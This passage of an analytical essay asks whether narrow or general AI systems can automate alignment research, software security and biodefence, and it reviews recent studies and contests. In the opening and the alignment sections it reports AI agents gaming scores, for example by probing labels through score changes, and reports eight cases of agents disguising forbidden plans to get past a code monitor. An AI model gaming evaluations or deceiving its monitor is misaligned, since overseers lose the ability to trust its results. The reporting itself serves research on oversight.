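The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One learned the correct label for a question by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. In mathematics, an agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer, which was usually right. The team disqualified the cheating it found. But some of these shortcuts also worked on the harder questions the team had set aside to catch them, so a good result on unfamiliar questions did not prove a method was sound.

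### Ten flaws and 28 researchers

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered a wider set of problems. The agents had to train each of ten flaws, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests, out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

For each flaw, four "librarian" agents first wrote a shared survey of the literature, with a recipe for every method they found. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the scores so far, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked any method that copied a stronger model's answers or used data from the tests. The agent then had about 30 minutes on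 one chip to train the model. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on.

Each flaw had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered,

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of c₁c₂c₃. A method that covers 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the distance has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of only 0.40. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent couldn't win by fixing one test and neglecting the others.

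The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the flaw. For all ten flaws, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods the team selected for further tests kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case they also reduced bad behaviour in Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns.

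The repairs probably weakened instruction following, though. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions, but their tests were so small that only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every method passed. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if the methods had no effect and the measurements were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand tries. Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

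For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year in AI safety and a paper on one of the flaws. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten flaws, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

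The humans were at a large disadvantage because they couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. Taking the best of roughly 150 attempts also inflates the agents' figure. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of 5 points, the top result would be about 13 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

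For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. This suggests that the agents gained more from trial and error than from better ideas. It also helps explain why 30 further runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that did not. In the April study, different starting points had helped a lot. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role people had played in that study. The August result suggests that agents may not need this help when they have a good score to aim at, but people still chose the flaws and the benchmarks.

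### The same model without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse on questions that no benchmark could settle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's write-up.

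Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents managed the engineering: they repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could help, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

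AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon enter runaway self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own scaffold, failed on the second question in most of the same ways, so the result is not limited to one model. But it may not hold for newer models, and the team plans to repeat the experiment with them.

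### Using checkable research to check the rest

If agents can speed up only the work that has a good score, the rest will soon hold them back. Suppose a share s of alignment research has such a score, and agents do that part k times as fast. The whole then goes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. If s is 60% and k is 20, the field moves 2.3 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 2.5.

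To increase the share of alignment research that can be automated, Carlsmith would first automate the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then use it to make the rest easier to check. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how well people spot errors in an argument when two AI systems debate it. They could also study how a model's behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to tasks people can't check, and improve interpretability tools. People could then use the best of these methods to judge work that has no test, such as an overall safety strategy. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI researcher as good as the best humans will mostly take experimental work of the kind people already do.

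The Anthropic studies support the first half of this plan, at least for problems where results can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with it. Both of their questions were ordinary experimental research, which Carlsmith hopes to automate early, but the agents couldn't write good papers on them, even though experts could easily judge the results. Carlsmith expects research to be easier to automate when experts can judge it well, since developers can train a model on their judgements. However, this training would be very slow if each judgement took an expert days. AI reviewers would be faster, and they rejected the bad drafts, but the study had no good paper to test whether they would accept one.

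Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on reviews leaves the errors that reviewers miss, so automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Suppose 100 papers contain errors, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Of the 26 flawed papers that get through, 18 contain subtle errors. If approval is the reward, the next model will learn to avoid obvious errors but not subtle ones. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on AI to be stronger. They also expect AI to make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. An agent might, for example, save a secret test under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

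Automation also worsens the problem of counting papers that share an assumption as independent evidence, because the same model may write them all. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used one published technique, and agents working on the same flaw read the same survey and each other's results. Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, and served as both questioner and judge in Petri. A hundred successes from this system are much weaker evidence than a hundred from separate laboratories. The benchmarks reduce the problem a little, since they came from many sources and some used fixed scoring rules.

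Neither study can show how common undetected errors are. But a test meant to expose the April shortcuts missed them, and an automatic check missed the August losses in instruction following. In both cases people noticed only because they looked beyond the score. Chen and colleagues consider their task fairly safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. The benchmark does remove human judgment from the scoring, but someone still has to judge whether a model that does well on honesty benchmarks will be honest in use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for this.

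Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would also help Carlsmith's plan. In one, an AI could hide errors in a collection of papers while a team of people and AI assistants tries to find them. In another, non-experts could judge work with and without AI help. Experts can already check this work, so researchers would know when the help misleads the non-experts. In its April summary, Anthropic hoped that weak-to-strong training itself might eventually teach agents to judge vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. The failed trial on Sonnet 4 shows that this is still far off.

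### What did the agents need general abilities for?

Much of the agents' work was search, which narrow programs do well. An ordinary optimiser can vary how fast a model learns, how long it trains and which data it sees, and keep whatever scores best. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a more rigid system that works partly this way. A general model invents prompts that trigger a flaw, and an agent then adjusts the training settings and the mix of data over 30 rounds. On an outside test of flattery, one model's failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The settings mattered a great deal, since those chosen for one model cut another's score on a knowledge test from 46% to 12%. A language model chose the settings in A3, but that step searches a short list of numbers, and an ordinary optimiser might do it just as well.

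An optimiser might achieve more if it could choose from a list of published training methods. The August agents mostly refined known techniques, so such a list would cover a large part of what they tried. A fair test would give the optimiser the same 150 attempts as the agents and score it the same way, but neither Anthropic study included such a test.

The most relevant evidence favours general models. While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues considered an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the ideas that score well. This search uses only the final score, so if a good idea fails because of one bad setting, it may drop the whole approach. An agent can read the training logs, find the bad setting and try again. The team also found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test before committing to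 a large one. The team made these observations during development and did not confirm them at full scale.

Other steps clearly drew on broad knowledge. The agents wrote programs for methods that no menu listed in full, and they had to invent training data. Their best method for addressing deception used pairs of passages that differed only in whether one statement was true. These pairs taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read. Writing such data takes knowledge of facts, language and how people pressure each other, which fits Hubinger's objection that a system ignorant of humans can't do alignment research. Reading the literature also seemed to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

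So the work needed general models, but it's much less clear that it needed general agents. The August agents each had one flaw to fix, a limited time to train, and a monitor that had to approve their code. Removing their internet access made no detectable difference, again in a single run, so a developer could perhaps keep such a system offline. That would be a general model in narrow use, even though it would make many decisions without a person. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had far more freedom, with access to the open web, an email account and rented machines, but still lacked the judgement needed for their questions.

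Confinement would still need care. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most were harmless reruns in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. Carlsmith points out that alignment research exposes an AI to unusually dangerous subjects, such as human psychology and computer security. He thinks AI systems that are not agents could do some of the work, which would avoid part of the danger.

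An automated researcher may not need to be more capable than the model it works on. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but couldn't change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten flaws, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours Sonnet's version, because Sonnet had been trying to raise its score on that same audit. If the result holds up, it weakens Pachocki's case for training much smarter models to help with alignment, but only a little, because the two models were nearly equal in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index.

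## Can specialised systems harden software against AI-enabled attackers?

Software security suits narrow systems better than alignment research does, because a computer can check much of the work. For example, it can run a program on the input that is supposed to trigger a bug. Defenders have long built tools around checks like this, and in recent years they have added language models to those tools.

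### From a suspicious line to an installed repair

Defenders deal with a vulnerability in five stages: scan, detect, triage, patch and deploy. Scanning means deciding where to look. The core of FreeBSD, an operating system, has about 35,000 files, so a scanner must either use little compute per file or choose well which files to examine. Detection means identifying what is wrong with a piece of code once the scanner has reached it.

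Triage means separating real bugs from false alarms, and serious bugs from trivial ones. A tool called a sanitizer makes this much easier for memory bugs, because it stops a program as soon as the program accesses memory it shouldn't, and records where that happened. But a sanitizer won't detect a bug that lets one customer read another customer's invoices if the bug involves no invalid memory access.

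To patch a bug, an engineer has to fix the cause without breaking anything users rely on. Deploying the fix then means releasing it and getting everyone to install it. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* lists restarting the browser as part of the process, because the update only takes effect after a restart. An attacker doesn't have to patch or deploy anything, so a defender who is equally good at finding bugs can still be too slow.

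### DARPA's contest

The largest test of automated defence so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. For about 143 hours, their systems worked without human help on real open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 bugs, mostly modelled on old ones.

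*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the code and results of all seven systems. Every system used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing is fast, but it rarely produces by chance an input with a complicated format, such as a valid PDF file. Most teams therefore had a language model read the code and write a short script to produce inputs in the right format, which the fuzzer then varied. Many also told the model which parts of the program the fuzzer had failed to reach, so that it could write an input that would reach them.

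Most teams also used language models and conventional analysis programs to pick out suspicious functions, then had an agent try to write an input that would trigger a bug in each one. Even a failed attempt could give the fuzzer a good starting point. To repair a bug, a model proposed a patch, and ordinary software rebuilt the program, ran the crashing input again and usually ran the project's own tests. If the patch failed, the model could use the result to try again.

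According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%. They also found bugs that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues'. The average patch took 45 minutes.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, whether it is an input that proves a bug exists, a patch, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle that links these. One bug can therefore count several times, and for several teams. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each planted bug they patched. A single team would not have to pay for seven systems doing the same work, but neither the per-task nor the per-bug figure includes the cost of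 building a system.

To see how much the AI had added, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same bugs and gave it an advantage by pointing it at the right parts of each program. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contestants found 22 that it missed. In 15 of those cases, the organisers had shown them a recent code change that contained the bug, which greatly narrowed the search. One team added little to plain fuzzing except language models and still found several of the 22, so the models probably account for most of the extra finds.

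However, the team with the second-highest score for finding bugs used language models only for supporting tasks, such as writing inputs for the fuzzer. The scores are hard to compare because several systems broke down partway through. The winner, Team Atlanta, owed much of its lead to a system that kept running. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

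Patching was less reliable than the automatic checks suggested. Zhang and colleagues gave the crashing inputs to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on a model from early 2025. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 repairs that passed every automatic check. Some patches stopped an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. Another stopped an image library from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. About four in five patches from each of the top two teams were correct, but two other teams got fewer than one in three right. Today's models would presumably do better, but the automatic checks would still miss a wrong colour if no test covered it.

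None of the seven systems was strictly narrow, because all of them used general language models. Only one team deployed a model it had trained further for the contest. But much of the rest of the systems was conventional software, and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, avoided the most powerful reasoning models. It split the work into small tasks and used language models only where older tools fell short.

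This kind of specialisation makes a system harder to use elsewhere. The organisers had supplied the small programs that feed inputs to each project, and someone has to write these for any new project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had still found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. But Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for medical devices, whose software typically comes as machine code without the source code.

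### Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google uses a similar mixture on software that people already rely on. Big Sleep, an agent built by DeepMind and Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, searches for unknown vulnerabilities. In 2025 it found a vulnerability that only attackers had known about in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google's *A summer of security* claims that this was probably the first time an AI agent had directly stopped attackers from using a vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* notes that Google refused to explain how this happened, so outsiders can't check the claim. Big Sleep's search also drew on information that Google's threat-intelligence staff had gathered about attackers.

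*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes Google's agent for repairing code. A general Gemini model uses a debugger, fuzzers and other analysis programs to find the cause of a bug and test its patch. Another model compares the old and new code for unwanted changes in behaviour. In one case, the crash report showed a memory overflow, but the cause was a mistake elsewhere in how the program tracked nested elements in a document. In six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. People reviewed every patch before Google submitted it. Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches the reviewers rejected, so we can't tell from the 72 fixes whether the review is still necessary.

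CodeMender can also protect code before anyone finds a bug in it. Google had it annotate parts of libwebp, an image library, so that the compiler inserts a check on the size of each piece of memory the program uses. According to Popa and Flynn, these checks would have made it impossible to exploit a flaw that an attacker used against iPhones a few years ago. Like a formal proof, the checks protect against a whole class of bugs. The general model does the tedious annotation, but the compiler, a strictly narrow program, provides the protection.

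### Did it take Mythos to find these bugs?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release widely. Selected companies and open-source developers received it first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. It also found a 16-year-old bug in the video library FFmpeg, which fuzzers had tested heavily for years. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is some of the best evidence that defenders benefit from more general AI.

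In their simple scaffold, the model first ranked a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then read the code, starting with the most promising files, guessed where bugs might be, and ran the program to test their guesses. Another copy discarded reports that were correct but unimportant, and human professionals checked the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them to developers. The professionals gave exactly the same severity rating as the model on 89% of 198 reports. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings.

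Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos with earlier models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos caused 595. That is a large improvement, but Mythos had a much larger lead in turning bugs into working attacks. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, also describes this in *Mythos* as a bigger advance than the improvement in detection.

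Within two days, Stanislav Fort published a reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort is the founder of AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding and fixing bugs. He took a FreeBSD bug that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the function that contained it, and gave that function to eight small or cheap models with a description of where its data came from. The bug is a missing length check, and all eight models found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD bug is much subtler, and only one of eight models fully explained it, although the prompt had told them to consider what happens when a counter wraps around.

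This shows that a small model can recognise some serious bugs when given the right code. It doesn't show that the model could find that code among millions of lines, or that it can tell vulnerable code from safe code. Fort later tested the second ability by giving six of the models both the original function and the repaired one, three times each. They reported the bug in all 18 runs on the original, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired version. Five of the six models did so at least once.

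False alarms at that rate would make a scanner useless, because safe functions far outnumber broken ones. Most safe code looks less suspicious than a function someone has just repaired, so the rate in practice would probably be lower. But if 10 of 10,000 functions contained a bug, even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 200 false reports for at most 10 correct ones.

Fort answered that the software around the model has to catch these errors. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model. The model first writes a briefing on the file, then looks for bugs, and further calls check over several rounds whether each finding is real. The model can search the code but can't run it. Across six models, the scanner found the FreeBSD bug in 13 of 18 runs on the original file and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file.

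Fort included three models in both tests. With the scanner, they correctly ignored the repaired bug in 8 of 9 runs, up from 5, but detected the original bug in only 6 of 9, down from 9. Triage may have discarded real findings along with false ones, though the task was also harder because the models had to search a whole file.

Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD core, 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. The scan and the other experiments together cost under $100. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic triage. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. This is much better evidence than the first test, because nobody told the scanner where to look. But Fort doesn't report how many of the reviewed findings were false or what the unreviewed ones were. The scanner also reliably found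 only a handful of the bugs that AISLE's full system had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and Fort doesn't claim that it found the OpenBSD bug.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test in which five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received the whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability, eight times each. None gave a complete answer for either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD bug. Opus 4.6 identified the right function in the FreeBSD file in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting something else. When the models received only the relevant function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD bug every time, but Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD bug in just one of eight runs.

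Semgrep's test shows how much easier detection becomes once something has narrowed the search, but it doesn't rule out that older models could have found these bugs. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of failing eight runs in a row, and Anthropic ran its scaffold on OpenBSD a thousand times. Semgrep also counted a report of any other bug as a miss, even if that bug was real. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports better results from running models inside a coding agent. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD finding, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, for less than $30 per file.

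Even if Fort is right, he has not shown that narrow systems can replace general ones, because his small models are general language models used for narrow tasks. His results weaken the claim that defenders need the most powerful models, which matters for Pachocki's argument, but they provide little evidence about how well a model trained only on code would do.

AISLE's commercial system is somewhat more specialised, because it includes open models that the company has trained further on security. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that AISLE's system found 6 of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in curl, a program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. In the Firefox browser, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026. Curl is smaller and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly,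 so these results don't show which system is better.

### Bugs that don't crash anything

Most of these tests used memory bugs, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) reported results for a different kind of bug, in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they request. These bugs don't crash the program, so a tool has to work out who should have access to what.

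People had confirmed 144 such bugs in four projects. Mythos found 20 of them (13.9%), and 80% of its reports were correct. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and GLM 5.2, an open model that cost $4.29 per run, found 16.0%. Mythos was at a disadvantage because it ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of bug at once, and Semgrep scored its reports by a different method. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which model is best.

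The scaffold made a larger difference than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many bugs with the best of three scaffolds as with the worst. The highest score with a custom scaffold was 72.2%. This is encouraging for specialised systems, but Semgrep sells one and so has an interest in the result. Without a custom scaffold, every model missed more than 60% of the bugs, so a clean report from any of them would have been poor evidence that the software was safe.

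### Attacks on simulated networks

Defenders have to protect whole networks as well as individual programs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack a whole network, using simulations called cyber ranges. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved similar results on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company's network. GPT-5.5 was publicly available, so restricting Mythos did not keep this ability from the public. However, AISI's first results came from an early version of Mythos, and the version Anthropic released in April seems more capable.

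The Last Ones has no active defenders. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that the model's attacks succeed as long as the network is "small, weakly defended and vulnerable". The result is a good reason to fix badly protected networks, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed against a hospital with a competent security team. The test also measures only the attacker, so AISI would have to run the same attack against different kinds of defender to find out whether the defence needs a general agent.

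### Where narrow systems are enough

Strictly narrow tools can do much of the scanning. Semgrep found that a language model consistently did better when a conventional program first picked out suspicious code for it to examine than when it was given whole files. A fuzzer is often enough to detect memory bugs in C, but detecting bugs that involve complicated formats or permissions currently requires a model that can work out what the code is for. A cheap general model may be enough for straightforward bugs, while stronger models still do better on subtle ones like the OpenBSD bug.

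A narrow tool can also do the most important part of triage for memory bugs. Carlini's team sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found and a sanitizer had confirmed, and all of them were real. Other bugs take judgement, and larger models don't always judge better. Fort showed more than 25 models a piece of code that looked vulnerable but discarded the user's input. A model with 3.6 billion active parameters got this right, while most of the Anthropic models he tested did not. One easy example doesn't establish that small models are better at triage, but it is a reason to test models on the actual job before paying for a larger one.

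Patching is the stage that most needs general models, because a good repair depends on what the program's users expect. Confined agents with good tests can write the patches, and people can review them. Nothing in the results from DARPA or Google suggests that an agent needs freedom to act outside the project it is repairing. The limited capacity for human review is a more serious problem. If AI finds bugs faster than people can check repairs, defenders will have to rely more on automatic checks, which let through many bad patches in DARPA's contest.

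Deployment depends mainly on people and organisations. When Anthropic announced Mythos, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, partly because human checking slowed the reports. Organisations may also take a long time to install a repair once it exists. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an ARPA-H official's estimate that patching a vulnerability takes 491 days on average in healthcare, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Hospitals and utilities often run customised equipment on which they can't easily test a patch. Tools that test repairs automatically, like those the DARPA teams built, could shorten this delay, but someone still has to approve installing the update.

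## Can specialised biological models defend against engineered pandemics?

Biodefence depends on the physical world even more than cyber defence does. A company can send a software patch to a million computers in a day, but somebody has to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. An attacker also has to make something physical that spreads from person to person. Defenders can therefore try to keep the attacker from getting the materials, detect an outbreak early, and protect people once it is under way.

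### Screening DNA orders

Biologists usually buy the DNA they need from companies that make it to order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* compares the screening of these orders to a security check. The DNA supplier checks the requested sequence against databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

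Narrow software makes the comparison by looking for sequences that resemble known threats. Many genes describe a protein, and what a protein does depends largely on its shape. But two proteins with rather different sequences can have similar shapes. Scientists take advantage of this when they use AI protein-design tools to develop medicines and industrial enzymes. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft noticed that the same tools might produce versions of a toxin that screening software would not recognise.

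Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this in computer simulations and confirmed the gap. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study, reports that not all of the screening tools could reliably detect the redesigned proteins. The team treated the gap like a software vulnerability and, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), warned the DNA industry's consortium and experts in federal agencies before publishing. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of joint work on a patch, which went to DNA companies worldwide. The engineering news site GlobalSpec reports that the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.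 Nobody made the proteins, so it's unclear how many would have worked.

The design tools that exposed the gap and the software that closed it were both narrow, and human experts did the rest of the work. This is a good result for narrow systems, but ten months is a long time if design tools keep improving, and the next generation may require another patch. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* similarly argues that a screening tool that passes a test today may not be adequate in a year.

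Better software also doesn't help at a company that doesn't screen its orders. Screening in the United States was largely voluntary until the White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use software that the government's standards agency, NIST, has verified, and NIST will run its own simulated attacks on the software. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse jobs that verified software has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress.

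In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio say they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to the suppliers that screen, meeting both targets would mean that a customer who picked a supplier at random would face a working check at least 72% of the time. An attacker would look for a supplier with weak screening, so they also want to make it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

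Many of those suppliers are outside the United States. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about 34%. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that the British government is considering its own screening law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. That seems plausible for large exporters but less so for companies that sell only at home.

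### Finding a virus that nobody is looking for

Most tests for a virus look for a sequence chosen in advance, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing works without a preselected target. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm explains that a laboratory breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and sequences them, producing results called reads. Software matches the reads to known organisms and sets aside unfamiliar ones that might belong to a new threat.

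The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio, is most concerned about a "stealth" pathogen, such as a faster-spreading relative of HIV that infects many people before anyone becomes ill. Hospitals would notice such a virus far too late, but sewage contains traces from almost everyone in a city, whether or not they feel sick.

*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents data from CASPER, an American network that collected 1,206 samples at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. In November 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) reported that it had expanded to 31 sewage sites in 19 cities and was also collecting 400 to 800 nasal swabs a week. This is a serious start, but most places have nothing like it. Grants provide much of CASPER's funding.

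How much does early detection help? Suppose that infections double every three days. If a system detects the virus when a share p₁ of people is infected, and a better system would detect it at a smaller share p₂, the better system gains

3 × log₂(p₁ / p₂) days.

Detecting an outbreak when 0.1% of a population is infected, instead of 1%, means detecting it at a tenth of the size, or about 3.3 doublings earlier. In a city of ten million, the alarm comes when 10,000 people are infected instead of 100,000. That is about ten days earlier for a virus that doubles every three days, and about 100 days earlier for a stealth virus that doubles once a month.

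Earlier detection requires more sequencing. The Nucleic Acid Observatory measures sensitivity by the share of reads that come from a virus when 1% of people have it. Suppose this share is one in ten million, and the software needs 100 matching reads to raise an alarm. If the virus's share of reads is proportional to the number of infections, detecting it at 1% takes a billion reads, and detecting it at 0.1% takes ten billion. If infections grow tenfold every ten days, a further increase to a hundred billion reads gains only another ten days. A laboratory that takes a week to receive and process samples loses most of that gain.

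These figures vary a lot between viruses. The Observatory found that the covid virus is easy to detect in its samples, while cold viruses are harder. The source of the sample matters too. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes a project that studied aircraft sewage because long-distance travellers can carry a new pathogen around the world quickly. Earlier work had shown that detection can depend less on who contributes to a sample than on how much other microbes obscure the virus.

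Ordinary software does most of the analysis. One program flags reads that seem to join pieces from different sources, which can be a sign of engineering, and another reconstructs the genome around a flagged read. SecureBio has cut the running time of one slow step from hours to minutes and wants the whole process to run without human intervention, which would make it highly autonomous even though it does only one narrow task.

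Specialised AI may help with the reads that such software can't classify. METAGENE-1, a seven-billion-parameter model released in January 2025, was trained only on genetic sequences from sewage and could pick out reads from human pathogens better than earlier genomic models. A start-up, Radical Numerics, says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. That claim is hard to test for engineered pathogens that nobody has seen.

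### Antibodies, vaccines and viral escape

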